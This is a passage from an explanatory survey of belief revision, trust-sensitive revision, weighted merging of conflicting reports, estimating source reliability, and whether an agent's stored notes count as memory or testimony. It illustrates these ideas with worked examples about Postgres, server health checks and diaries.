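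The last row implies that an agent can learn less from two messages than from one message with the same content. Suppose the scanner reports "p if and only if s" and then, separately, "s". The agent learns nothing from either message, but it would have learned p if the scanner had sent the equivalent single message "p and s". An agent that stores only the widened reports can't recover p. It would do better to store the original reports with their source, and to combine all of a source's reports before widening them.

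Booth and Hunter point out that partitions can express more than a list of topics for each source. For instance, a combined health check may show whether at least one of two servers is running, but not which one or how many. Its partition puts the three situations with a running server in one group and the situation with none in another. If the check reports that both servers are running, the agent concludes only that at least one is.

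In one limiting case, all situations are in a single group, and no consistent report from the source changes the agent's beliefs. In the other, each situation has its own group, and the agent performs ordinary AGM revision.

Booth and Hunter also prove a representation result. An operation ∘ comes from some AGM revision and a partition for each belief set if and only if it satisfies nine postulates. Closure and extensionality are the same as in AGM, and these are the others:

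| Name | In words |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | The result is consistent exactly when φ is. |
| Proxy success | φ implies some sentence that the agent believes afterwards, and that sentence alone would have had the same effect. |
| Disjunctive inclusion | If the agent doesn't reject φ after hearing "φ or ψ", everything it then believes it would also believe after hearing φ. |
| Disjunctive factoring | After "φ or ψ", the agent believes what it would believe after φ, what it would believe after ψ, or what these two have in common. |
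| Disjunctive extension | If the agent rejects φ after "φ or ψ", it also rejects φ after "φ or ψ or θ". |
| Disjunctive equivalence | Replacing either part of "φ or ψ" with a sentence that has the same effect on its own makes no difference. |
| Deficit makeup | If the agent would believe at least as much after ψ as after φ, some sentence that implies φ has the same effect as ψ. |

The proof recovers the partition from the agent's behaviour. Two situations are in the same group exactly when the agent would react the same way to a complete description of either. A developer could therefore test which distinctions an agent trusts a source to make without looking inside the agent.

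### Sources that gain by exaggerating

Trust-sensitive revision can treat a statement and its negation differently. Booth and Hunter show this with a lamp that needs two batteries. It is bright if both work, dim if one works and dark if neither does. You supply one battery, which you believe works, and a rival supplies the other. The rival tests the lamp in private, so you trust them only to tell whether it is bright, dim or dark.

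You believe the rival if they report that their battery is dead, but not if they report that it works, because they may have seen a dim light and assumed that the dead battery was yours. Widening turns the second report into "at least one battery works", which you already believed.

Suppose the rival wants you to believe that their battery works. Saying so won't convince you, but saying "both batteries work" will, because you trust them to recognise a bright light. A rival who saw only a dim light can therefore convince you by claiming more than they know. Making a claim vaguer never helps in this way, and in the two limiting cases no misreport helps.

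Booth and Hunter consider this neither surprising nor undesirable, because trusting someone to draw a distinction means accepting what follows from it. That reply is fair if the source is honest but has limited knowledge, but much weaker for web pages and unknown agents, which may be intended to mislead. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, separates the problem of limited knowledge from that of dishonesty. If the agent suspects a source of lying, it has little reason to believe any part of the message, and a partition based on expertise doesn't help.

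### Degrees of trust and groups of sources

Plain partitions don't settle which source to believe when two trusted sources disagree. Hunter and Booth (2015), in *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision*, replace each partition with distances between situations. The distance d(w, v) measures how strongly the agent trusts the source to tell w from v, and 0 means not at all. For any threshold, situations no further apart than the threshold form a group. These groups are a proper partition only if the distances satisfy

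d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}.

Hunter's 2014 version required only the usual triangle inequality, which doesn't prevent the groups from overlapping. For example, if x and y are 1 apart, y and z are 1 apart, and x and z are 2 apart, the groups overlap at threshold 1.

The agent combines conflicting reports by raising the threshold from 0 until the widened reports have a situation in common. Suppose a general practitioner reports an ear infection and skin cancer, and a specialist reports no skin cancer. The patient trusts the practitioner with strength 2 on ear infections but only 1 on skin cancer, and trusts the specialist with strength 2 on both. At threshold 0 the reports conflict. At threshold 1 the practitioner's report widens to "ear infection" and the specialist's stays the same, so the patient believes they have an ear infection and no skin cancer.

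Since the threshold is the same for every source, a dispute about one question can cancel a report about another. If the patient trusts a nurse with strength 1 on fevers, the dispute about skin cancer also cancels the nurse's report of a fever, even though nobody contradicted it. The number of sources doesn't matter either, so a single source with strength 2 overrides ten sources with strength 1.

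Sources can also be trustworthy together on a claim when neither is trustworthy on it alone. *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Booth, 2023) gives the example of two zookeepers who watch a sick animal, one on the first day and the other on the second. Their manager should believe the second keeper's report that the animal has eaten, but not a report that it hasn't, because that keeper wasn't there on the first day. If both keepers jointly report that it hasn't eaten, the manager should believe them.

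Hunter and Booth give each source a set of sentences on which the manager trusts it. The manager revises by the strongest sentence in the set that the report implies. Any partition can be expressed as such a set, but some sets have no matching partition, since a source can now be trustworthy on "it has eaten" and not on "it has not eaten". For a group, they take the union of the members' sets. This rule doesn't produce the intended result in their own example. Each keeper's set contains only "it has eaten", so the union does too, and the manager still doesn't accept the joint report. They acknowledge that the framework doesn't capture some intuitions about joint trust, and leave the extra constraints to later work.

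Ordinary partitions can handle the joint report if the manager asks about each day separately. "It ate on neither day" then widens to "it didn't eat on the first day" when it comes from one keeper and "it didn't eat on the second day" when it comes from the other, and together these give the right conclusion. The second keeper's positive report then has to be "it ate on the second day", because the manager would learn nothing from an undated "it has eaten".

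### An agent's own notes as a source

None of these papers treats an agent's stored notes as a source, but the idea extends naturally to them. In a footnote, Booth and Hunter let an agent treat its own observations as reports from itself, which it trusts completely. Complete trust is reasonable for a test result the agent is looking at now, but less so for a note from last week, which may mix what the agent saw with what it concluded.

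Suppose an agent writes this note: "User said the project uses Postgres. Login test failed because the staging server was down." It had seen the user's message and the test result, so it is a reliable source on both. But it may have guessed the cause from one ambiguous line in a log. The partition it assigns to its earlier self should then group together situations that differ only in why the test failed. When the agent rereads the note, it believes that the user said this and that the test failed, but leaves the cause open.

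The agent still has to decide whether the user was right about Postgres, which depends on its partition for the user. If the note had read only "Project uses Postgres", the agent wouldn't know whether to apply that partition or the one for its own guesses. This approach also assumes that a note counts as testimony from an earlier self, which needs a separate defence.

The lamp example suggests being especially careful with conclusions. The rival's claim that their battery works may reflect what they believed before the test as well as the light they saw. Similarly, an agent that already suspected the server was down may read an unclear log as proof of an outage. Its note then combines the suspicion with the evidence, and a later reader can't separate them.

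### Where the partition comes from

All of this assumes that the agent already has a suitable partition for each source. Hunter's 2014 paper explicitly leaves out how trust develops. There are 15 partitions to choose from with two yes-or-no questions, and 4,140 with three.

Trusting the wrong report can be expensive. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House appeared on the Associated Press's Twitter account, and within two minutes the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.95%. Hackers later claimed responsibility for the report, and a former trader blamed the fall on programs that traded automatically on news. Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025) describe this case in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, where they defend separating the question of what to trust from that of what to believe given that trust. If the trusted data fit no possible situation, the agent must change what it trusts,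 but they too leave the procedure for doing so out of scope.

The objection seems serious for web pages and strangers, but less so for tools. A developer who knows that a health check only contacts the server can write down its partition directly. For other sources, the agent has to learn the partition from their record.

Hunter and Tadey, in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*, represent trust in a source with a trust graph, which gives a weight to the link between every pair of situations. When the source reports φ, the weight of every link between a φ-situation and a ¬φ-situation rises by 1 if the report turns out to be true and falls by 1 if it turns out to be false. To get distances that yield partitions, the program finds the heaviest link on each path between two situations and takes the smallest of these weights as the distance between them.

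In one example, a radio announcer starts with a weight of 4 for telling sunny from not sunny, and at most 2 for humidity. If the listener trusts only weights above a threshold of 3, the listener trusts the announcer only about sunshine. One false report of sunshine lowers the 4 to 3, and the announcer's reports then have no effect at that threshold.

The program can also weigh trust against the strength of existing beliefs. It raises each situation's rank by its distance to the nearest situation where the report is true, then shifts all the ranks so that the lowest is 0. A higher rank means a situation is less plausible. Suppose the agent ranks p three levels above ¬p, and a source with strength 2 reports p. The agent still believes ¬p, but the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. A second such report makes it believe p, even if that report is only a copy of the first. Speed is another problem, since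 Hunter and Tadey found revision prohibitively slow with ten yes-or-no questions.

In Hunter's *Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (2024), an agent checks past reports against its own observations. In one example, an investigator distrusts Alma, who reports that a door was forced and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan, whom the investigator trusts, denies both. The investigator then sees a crowbar, so trust in Alma rises by one fixed amount and trust in Juan falls by another. If trust in Alma passes the threshold for believing her, the investigator also believes her earlier report about the door. This is possible only if the investigator kept that report despite not believing it when it arrived.

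Hunter's method uses one number per source, so being right about crowbars makes Alma more credible on everything. It also raises trust whenever a report is consistent with the observation, even if the two are unrelated. A source could build trust with harmless remarks about other subjects and then use it to get a false claim believed. The agent would prevent this by giving credit only for reports that the observation confirms, and only on the question they answered. But it would then have fewer cases to learn from, and when it never observes the answer, it has to infer which sources are experts from how they disagree.

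## Combining conflicting reports by weight, and estimating the weights

After an agent has decided which parts of each source's report to trust, it may still have several reports that conflict. Prioritized merging settles such conflicts by rank alone. The usual alternative gives each source a numerical weight, so that many low-weight reports can together outweigh a high-weight one. The agent must then estimate the weights, which is hard when it can't check which sources were right.

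### Rules for merging

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review the standard theory. Belief merging starts from a collection E of reports, in which the same report can appear more than once, and a constraint μ that the result must obey. For instance, μ could be something the agent has checked for itself. Merging returns one body of beliefs, Δμ(E), and should meet these postulates:

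| Name | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IC0 | The result obeys the constraint. | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ |
| IC1 | If the constraint is consistent, so is the result. | If μ is consistent, so is Δμ(E) |
| IC2 | If the reports and the constraint are all compatible, the agent accepts everything. | If ⋀E ∧ μ is consistent, Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ |
| IC3 | Wording makes no difference. | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂) |
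| IC4 | Merging two reports does not favour either of them. | If φ and ψ both imply μ, Δμ({φ, ψ}) is consistent with φ if and only if it is consistent with ψ |
| IC5 | If two groups of sources, merged separately, leave some situations in common, those situations survive when the groups are merged together. | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) |
| IC6 | In that case, no other situations survive. | If Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) is consistent, Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) |
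| IC7 | A situation that was chosen stays chosen when the constraint becomes narrower but still allows it. | Δμ(E) ∧ ν ⊨ Δμ∧ν(E) |
| IC8 | If any chosen situation is still allowed, narrowing the constraint brings in no new ones. | If Δμ(E) ∧ ν is consistent, Δμ∧ν(E) ⊨ Δμ(E) |

IC7 and IC8 correspond to the two supplementary AGM postulates. When E contains a single report, merging is AGM revision of that report by μ. IC4, the fairness postulate, has no AGM counterpart, because AGM revision always favours one side.

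The nine postulates don't determine how much the number of sources behind a report should count. Majority operators satisfy a further condition, that any group of reports prevails if it is repeated often enough. Arbitration operators are instead meant to leave no source too dissatisfied. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats. Two want a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, one wants nothing built, and one wants the court and the car park but no large rent increase. Building two or more items would raise the rent. Under the majority operator in the example, the co-owners build all three and the rent rises, while under the arbitration operator they build either the court or the car park and the rent stays the same.

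None of the four had asked for that. It may be a good compromise between wishes, but a compromise between two accounts of a server's settings may be a configuration that nobody observed. Majority is the more natural starting point for factual reports if the sources are independent.

### The smallest weighted disagreement

The commonest way to build a merging operator is to measure how far each situation is from each report. The Hamming distance between two situations is the number of yes-or-no questions on which they differ. The distance d(w, φ) from a situation w to a report φ is the distance from w to the nearest situation where φ is true. With weights k₁ to kₙ for the n reports, the total is

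D(w) = k₁·d(w, φ₁) + k₂·d(w, φ₂) + … + kₙ·d(w, φₙ)

The agent believes whatever holds in all the situations that obey μ and have the smallest total.

Suppose the user says that the project uses Postgres (p) and the staging server is up (s). One web page says "not p" and another says "not p and not s". There is no constraint. The last three columns give the totals with equal weights, with weight 3 on the user, and with weight 3 on the user after two more pages say "not p".

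| Situation | User: p, s | Page A: ¬p | Page B: ¬p, ¬s | Equal weights | User at 3 | Two more pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p, s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| p, ¬s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| ¬p, s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ¬p, ¬s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the agent believes "not p" and is undecided on s. If the user's reports have weight 3, it believes both p and s. The two extra pages then make it give up p, but it still believes s.

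Each report here is a list of plain answers, so the calculation is a separate weighted vote on each question. The vote on p is first 3 to 2 for the user and then 3 to 4 against, while the vote on s stays 3 to 1. The questions can't be voted on separately when a report links them, as "p if and only if s" does, or when a constraint links them.

The choice of distance matters as much as the weights. The drastic distance is 0 if a report is entirely true in a situation and 1 otherwise. The two extra pages support page B's claim about Postgres and don't mention the server. With the drastic distance, they would still make the agent accept everything on page B, including its claim that the server is down.

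Unequal weights violate fairness by design. In the smallest example, from *Merging with unknown reliability* (Liberatore, 2021), one source says x, another says not x, and weights of 2 and 1 respectively make the merged result x.

### When numbers should beat rank

Under prioritized merging, with the user ranked above the pages, the agent would believe p and s however many pages disagreed. Weights can give the same result for a fixed set of reports. Liberatore notes that with n yes-or-no questions and m reports, giving one source a weight of n × m + 1 and the others a weight of 1 ensures that the agent accepts everything that source said, as far as the constraint allows. In the example with five reports, that weight is 11. But no fixed weight will stay large enough if pages keep arriving.

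Following the majority is right when sources are fallible, better than chance and independent. Konieczny, in *Propositional Belief Merging and Belief Negotiation Model*, appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which siding with the majority is rational if each juror has more than an even chance of being right. If eleven independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. An agent that ignored all eleven because one source with a 75% record disagreed would discard good evidence.

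Ranking sources works better than weighted voting when extra reports are easy to produce or share an origin, because their number is then weak evidence of the truth. It also suits questions that one source has the authority to settle. For example, no number of web pages should change an agent's belief about whether its user gave permission to delete a file. An agent can combine the two methods by ranking broad classes of source and counting weighted votes within each class.

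### What a weight means

A source's weight can be derived from the probability that it is right. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r, whichever answer is true. If it reports p, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of p by r/(1 − r). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the natural weight for the source is log(r/(1 − r)).

A source that is right 75% of the time multiplies the odds by 3. One that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9, so it counts as much as two of the first kind. The user's weight of 3 in the example is therefore correct if the pages are right 75% of the time and the user about 96%, because a source that is right about 96% of the time multiplies the odds by 27, or 3 × 3 × 3.

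The Hamming distance is appropriate when a source answers several questions and errs independently on each with chance 1 − r. Each additional disagreement between the source's report and a situation then multiplies the report's probability in that situation by (1 − r)/r. If all situations were equally probable at the start, minimising the weighted Hamming distance finds the most probable one. This justification fails if one mistake tends to cause others, as when a page describes the wrong project.

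If r is 0.5, the multiplier is 1 and the report changes nothing. If r is below 0.5, the report is evidence against its own content. With r = 0.2, for example, a report of "Postgres" divides the odds of Postgres by four. The corresponding weight is negative, whereas Liberatore's weighted merging allows only positive weights.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare this kind of source with another, which comes from Bovens and Hartmann. Their source knows the answer with chance t and otherwise guesses, saying "yes" with chance a. If it says "yes" to p, the odds of p are multiplied by

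(t + (1 − t)·a) / ((1 − t)·a)

The multiplier is never below 1. It equals 1 when t = 0, because the source is then only guessing and the agent learns nothing. With a = 0.5 and t = 0.5, the multiplier is 3, the same as for a source that is right 75% of the time.

A single report may therefore have the same effect in both models, but a known mistake has different effects. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a source either knows the truth and never errs, or guesses. One certain mistake therefore proves that the source is guessing, and its reports no longer count as evidence. Olsson's model keeps a probability distribution over all values of r from 0 to 1. One mistake shifts the distribution towards lower values, and enough mistakes lead the agent to treat the source as misleading and believe the opposite of what it reports.

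Reading a source's reports backwards is the right response to a thermometer with its scale reversed, but it is riskier with people and web pages. Merdes and colleagues point out that if systematic liars are rare, an agent may be more accurate if it never considers them, because it then can't mistake an honest source for a liar. A hostile source can also exploit an agent that reads it backwards by telling the truth when it wants the agent to believe the opposite.

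### Learning from cases with known answers

The simplest way to estimate r is to count how often the source was right. If the agent starts with a Beta(2, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.67, and then sees the source get 8 of 10 answers right, its new estimate is (2 + 8)/(3 + 10), or about 0.77.

A single reliability number may not be enough to describe a source, even on one question. Suppose a health check reports "up" 99% of the time when the server is up, but also 40% of the time when it is down, because it sometimes reads an old cached response. A report of "up" multiplies the odds that the server is up by only about 2.5, while a report of "down" multiplies the odds that it is down by 60. The agent should record the two error rates separately.

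von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this approach outcome-based and regard it as fairly unproblematic. Its weakness is that it assumes the final outcome is certain. Even the result that confirms a pregnancy test is an interpretation of what someone sees, so the agent has to trust something before it can grade anything else. They accept that in practice there is still an obvious difference between an untested source and an outcome that counts as known by ordinary standards.

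An agent can also work backwards to the weights from a merge whose correct result it later learned. *Belief revision by examples* (Liberatore, 2018) describes a vehicle whose two long-range sensors disagree about whether an object is a wall or a fence. As the vehicle gets closer, its vision system identifies a fence. The next time the sensors disagree, the vehicle has a reason to prefer the one that was right.

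In the Postgres example, suppose the agent inspects the project and finds that p and s are both true. If each page has weight 1 and the user has weight k, the totals are 3 for "p, s", k + 2 for "p, ¬s", k + 1 for "¬p, s" and 2k for "¬p, ¬s". The true situation has the lowest total only if k is more than 2, and further cases can narrow this range.

Sometimes no weights produce the right answer. Suppose the true situation is at distance 4 from each of two reports, while one false situation is at distances 1 and 5 from them and another is at distances 5 and 1. To rule out the first false situation, the second source must weigh more than three times as much as the first. To rule out the other, the first source must weigh more than three times as much as the second, so no pair of weights can do both. Liberatore suggests that the agent may then need to split a source by topic. Under this method,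 a single success also has a large effect on the estimated weights, even though a poor sensor will sometimes be right by luck. Counting successes and failures reduces the effect of luck.

### Unknown reliability is not equal reliability

An agent may have no track record for its sources. Liberatore's 2021 paper argues that giving them equal weights is then reasonable when merging preferences, where each person deserves an equal say, but not when merging beliefs. In its example, two sources grade three scenarios from 0 (most likely) to 3 (least likely).

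| Scenario | First source | Second source | Equal weights | First source counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent weights the sources equally, it settles on B. If it then learns that the first source is twice as reliable as the second, it is undecided between B and C. The new information makes the agent less certain, even though it contradicts nothing the agent knew. This happens because the agent had treated its ignorance about the sources as knowledge that they were equal.

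Liberatore proposes considering every set of positive weights and believing only what holds under all of them. At first, A, B and C all remain possible. Learning that the first source has double weight rules out A, so more information now gives a more definite result.

For the reports from the user and the two original pages, this rule excludes only "p, ¬s", because "¬p, s" is at least as close to every report and closer to page A's. Each of the other three situations ranks first under some weights, so the agent believes only that if the project uses Postgres, the server is up.

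The number of pages that say "not p" stops mattering too, because the user might be more reliable than all of them together. Liberatore defends this by listing widely held false beliefs, such as that Napoleon was short. The rule also breaks IC8, so a narrower constraint can bring back a situation that the agent had excluded.

The drawback is that the agent believes very little. But it usually knows something about its sources and can use that to restrict the weights. If it knows only that the user is more reliable than both pages together, the single remaining situation is "p, s".

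### Inferring expertise from disagreement

Even without known answers, the pattern of reports contains some information. In each round, Konieczny's method widens the reports of the sources furthest from the others, for example to include every situation that differs from one already included on a single question, until all the reports are compatible. With the user and the two pages, the method widens the user's report first, and the agent ends up believing "not p" with no view on s, as it did with equal weights. If only the user knows the project, the method has penalised the expert for disagreeing with uninformed sources.

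*Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment* (Liberatore, 2016) estimates reliability by trial and error. The agent assumes that certain sources are reliable, merges the reports on that basis, and checks whether the result fits the assumption. If a supposedly unreliable source is compatible with everything the agent accepted, the agent discards the assumption. This can rule out some reliability orderings without outside evidence. But if each source has made only one report, the surviving assumptions lead to the same conclusions as treating all the reports equally. An agent therefore needs several reports from each source and a record of which source made each report.

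In Singleton and Booth's *Who's the Expert?* (2022), an agent infers the facts and each source's expertise together. A partition represents each source's expertise, as in trust-sensitive revision, but here the agent does not know the partitions in advance. Reports concern different cases, such as different patients, and a source's expertise is the same in every case. One source, such as a laboratory test, is completely reliable. The others are honest, so a report can be false only where it goes beyond the source's expertise.

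In one example, a blood test shows that patient 1 has condition X. Doctor A says that patient 2 also has X, and Doctor B says that patient 2 doesn't. The agent then learns that Doctor A had said patient 1 didn't have X, which shows that Doctor A lacks expertise on X. If the agent assumes that sources are experts unless the reports show otherwise, it resolves the conflict about patient 2 by trusting Doctor B and concludes that patient 2 doesn't have X.

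Singleton and Booth study two ways of making that optimistic assumption precise. With a conditioning operator, the agent ranks combinations of facts and source expertise by plausibility before any reports arrive, then picks the most plausible combinations that fit the reports. A score-based operator adds a penalty to each combination for every report. In their main example, the penalty is the number of situations where the report is false but which the source can't tell apart from ones where it is true.

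Suppose source i says p about two projects, and source j says not p about the first. A conditioning operator that treats i and j alike favours neither, so it may leave p undecided for the second project, even though nobody contradicted i there. Singleton and Booth prove that no conditioning operator with a few natural properties can always accept a report when there is no reason to reject it.

The score-based operator does believe i about the second project. The total penalty is 1 if i is the expert, from j's report, and 2 if j is the expert, from i's two reports. But this also makes the agent side with i on the first project, just because i made more reports. The totals would be the same if i had repeated its first report instead of making a different second one. Singleton and Booth acknowledge that the operator does not ignore duplicates, which matters a good deal when a source can send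 as many messages as it likes.

### Grading sources by what the agent already believes

An agent that has no outcomes to check reports against can still judge a source by comparing its reports with what the agent already believes. This is often sensible, as when someone loses credibility by saying that the Earth is flat. Von Sydow and colleagues cite evidence that people do adjust their trust in this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their views of a claim and its source together, and their results support the Bovens–Hartmann model.

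The danger is circularity. The agent distrusts a source because it disagrees, and then keeps its belief because the source that disagreed is untrustworthy. Olsson's model makes the process explicit. Let P be the agent's probability for the reported claim, τ(x) its distribution over the source's reliability x, and m the mean of τ. After the report,

P′ = m·P / (m·P + (1 − m)(1 − P))

τ′(x) = τ(x) · (x·P + (1 − x)(1 − P)) / (m·P + (1 − m)(1 − P))

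Suppose a scanner of unknown reliability checks the project four times, erring independently each time, and always reports "not Postgres". Two agents start with the same Beta(2, 1) distribution for the scanner, but one is 90% sure of Postgres and the other is undecided. The equations give:

| Reports so far | First agent: belief in Postgres | First agent: trust | Second agent: belief in Postgres | Second agent: trust |
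| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.55 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.47 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.36 | 3% | 0.79 |

After two reports, the first agent's trust has fallen below 0.5, so it treats each further "not Postgres" report as evidence for Postgres. The two agents' beliefs are diverging even though they have seen the same evidence.

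Part of the fault is that Olsson's equations store belief and trust as separate distributions. After the first report, the agent's views on the scanner and the database are linked, because either the scanner is good and the project doesn't use Postgres, or the scanner is poor and the project does. Storing the two separately loses this link. An agent that kept all four reports and applied Bayes' rule to both unknowns together would, after k reports, have multiplied the odds of "not Postgres" by k + 1. The first agent's belief in Postgres would then fall to 82%, 75%, 69% and 64%. The order of mixed reports would also no longer matter.

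Joint updating doesn't completely remove the circularity. A scanner that is right 90% of the time in a project without Postgres produces the same reports as one that is right 10% of the time in a project with it. The agent can distinguish the two only by its initial opinions, however many reports arrive. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they examine solves this bootstrapping problem.

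Simulations suggest that agents often gain little by grading sources in this way. In earlier work that von Sydow and colleagues summarise, isolated agents received ten pieces of evidence in each of 1,000 runs per setting. Those that updated their trust with Olsson's model did about as well as those that kept it fixed, and slightly worse when the evidence was better than chance. Agents whose initial beliefs matched the true base rates benefited somewhat from updating trust, although their errors remained large in many settings.

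Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds. Among agents that communicated, those that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than those with fixed trust, but the fixed-trust agents later overtook them when the evidence was right 66% of the time. Some networks of trust-updating agents had by then split into stable opposing camps, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own view, even though no agent was motivated to protect its opinion.

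An isolated agent with fixed trust learns slowly, but von Sydow and colleagues argue that it will eventually reach the truth if its evidence is better than chance, because its beliefs never change how it reads the next report. A practical agent can partly prevent its beliefs from biasing its trust by grading a source only on questions it has settled by other means. To decide whether to trust the wiki about Postgres, it can check the wiki's other claims about the project's configuration against the files themselves, ignoring its current opinion about Postgres.

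## What standing an agent's own past notes have

An agent can estimate how reliable a wiki or a scanner is, but its own notes may not be a source at all. If a note is like a memory, the agent already believes its contents and can carry on, just as someone walking home doesn't first weigh the evidence that they remember their address correctly. If it is more like a witness statement, the agent needs some reason to trust it.

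Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, approaches the same question for people through the example of a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective tells the chief of police his conclusion but not the clues. Whether the detective's belief is justified depends on how good the clues were, while whether the chief's belief is justified depends on his evidence that the detective is reliable. Years later, the detective has forgotten the case and finds his conclusion in an old diary. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the chief's position.

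### The diary view

According to the diary view, all remembering works like reading that diary. When people seem to remember p, at first they learn only that they seem to remember it. Whether they may then believe p depends on their grounds for assuming that their apparent memories match what they once concluded and that their conclusions are usually true. Defenders of this view include Descartes and, more recently, Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock.

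Barnett tests the view on someone who came to believe p on Monday for good reasons and q on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday this person recalls both conclusions without going over the reasons. They have forgotten nothing, reconsidered nothing and learned nothing relevant. The argument then runs:

1. Since nothing has changed, the person still holds each belief for the original reasons.
2. If reasons justify a belief, they are the reasons for which the person holds it. Barnett calls this premise Connection.
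3. The reasons for p are good and the reasons for q are bad, so p is justified on Wednesday and q is not.
4. Under the diary view, both beliefs are equally justified, because the person's evidence about their own memory favours neither.
5. The diary view is therefore false.

This argument doesn't carry over to witnesses. Suppose Sherlock, who has good reasons, tells you p, and Clouseau, who has bad ones, tells you q. Nothing you know favours either man. Some philosophers hold that witnesses pass on the justification of their own beliefs, so that you should believe only Sherlock. Barnett argues against this as follows, with O for "you ought", B for believing and W for withholding belief:

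1. If you ought not to believe q, you ought to withhold belief in it: O(¬Bq) → O(Wq).
2. You ought not to believe p while withholding belief in q, since you have no reason to prefer Sherlock: O¬(Bp ∧ Wq).
3. So it can't be that you ought to believe p and ought to withhold belief in q: ¬(O(Bp) ∧ O(Wq)).
4. So it can't be that you ought to believe p and ought not to believe q: ¬(O(Bp) ∧ O(¬Bq)).

The first premise looks too strong if the same evidence can permit several attitudes. Barnett therefore supports it with a weaker claim, Existence, that at least one attitude to each proposition is justified whatever your evidence. If you aren't justified in believing q, you are justified in withholding belief.

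The second premise fails for ordinary memory, because the person still has the bad reasons for q and can drop q after reviewing them. It holds again for an old diary. If you read the entries "p" and "q" but not the pages with your reasons, you can't reasonably believe one and doubt the other, even though you wrote both. Barnett therefore draws the line between memory and a diary, not between oneself and other people.

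Pollock would reject the first step of the argument about memory. He points out that people can keep only about seven items in mind, and he counts only those as their current reasons. On his view, someone who recalls a conclusion without its premises believes it because they seem to remember it. Barnett replies that people's reasons for a view they have held for years don't change whenever their attention moves. Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, also challenges the contrast between memory and testimony, defending the idea that a speaker can pass reasons on to a listener much as memory retains them.

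Pollock's picture fits language models fairly well, whatever its merits for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as a function whose output depends only on its input, with no memory between calls. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) adds that external memory never updates the model and is just more context for it to read. An agent that opens a new session and reads "the project uses Postgres" therefore has only that sentence to go on, like the detective with the diary, unless it also retrieves the grounds. Within a single session, the original evidence may still be in the context. If it is, the comparison with memory is apt, because the agent can go back and check.

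### When a notebook counts as memory

This assumes that the note is outside the agent's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some written records are part of their user's mind. In Barnett's version of their example, Otto has chronic memory loss and relies on a notebook. On Monday a trusted source tells him that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and the source. On Wednesday he looks up only the address. Clark and Chalmers would say that he also believed on Tuesday that the museum was on 53rd Street, before opening the notebook, because the notebook plays the role that memory plays for other people.

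Barnett doubts that Otto's notebook plays the same role as memory, but accepts that if it is part of Otto's mind, his reason on Wednesday is still what the source told him, and the rules for memory apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* reports another objection, from Kourken Michaelian, that comparing the notebook to memory treats human memory as pure storage, whereas people partly reconstruct what they remember.

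Whether a note counts as one of the agent's beliefs depends on how the agent uses it. Otto uses his notebook habitually and systematically. An agent comes closest to this if it loads the same short file into every session and acts on it without further checks. A note among thousands that a search may or may not return is more like a book on a shelf. In the earlier hike example, it would be odd to say that the agent believed the hike was off while it was answering from the old plan. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* gives further reasons for doubt: one agent can switch between stores, several agents can share parts of one, and a model's output can contradict its own records.

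Calling a note a belief wouldn't make it safer to rely on. If an outsider edited Otto's notebook, Otto would have a new belief without any new evidence. The agent would still need a rule for what to do when it reads the note.

### Keeping the justification a belief once had

The main alternative to the diary view is preservationism. *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory* (Frise, 2017) defines it as the view that if someone forms a justified belief and memory keeps it until some later time, the belief is prima facie justified at that time, that is, justified unless there is a reason against it.

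The first problem is forgotten evidence. Many people know that there were three Punic Wars but can't say how they learned it. Preservationism explains why they may keep believing it, since the belief was justified when they formed it. A note whose source has been lost raises the same problem.

The second is stored beliefs. At any moment people are thinking about almost none of what they believe, so a feeling of remembering can't justify the beliefs they aren't thinking about. Preservationism covers these beliefs too. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, argues instead that if believing something requires a mental representation of it, people have no stored beliefs to justify. This argument depends on how human memory works. An agent's store does contain explicit sentences, but it is unclear whether the agent believes them while they are unread.

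The third is forgotten defeat, where someone forms a belief despite a reason to doubt it (a defeater) and later forgets that reason. For example, an agent might write "Postgres, according to an outdated wiki" and later shorten this to "Postgres". Many philosophers deny that forgetting can improve a belief's standing. Preservationism fits their view, because a belief that was never justified has no justification to preserve.

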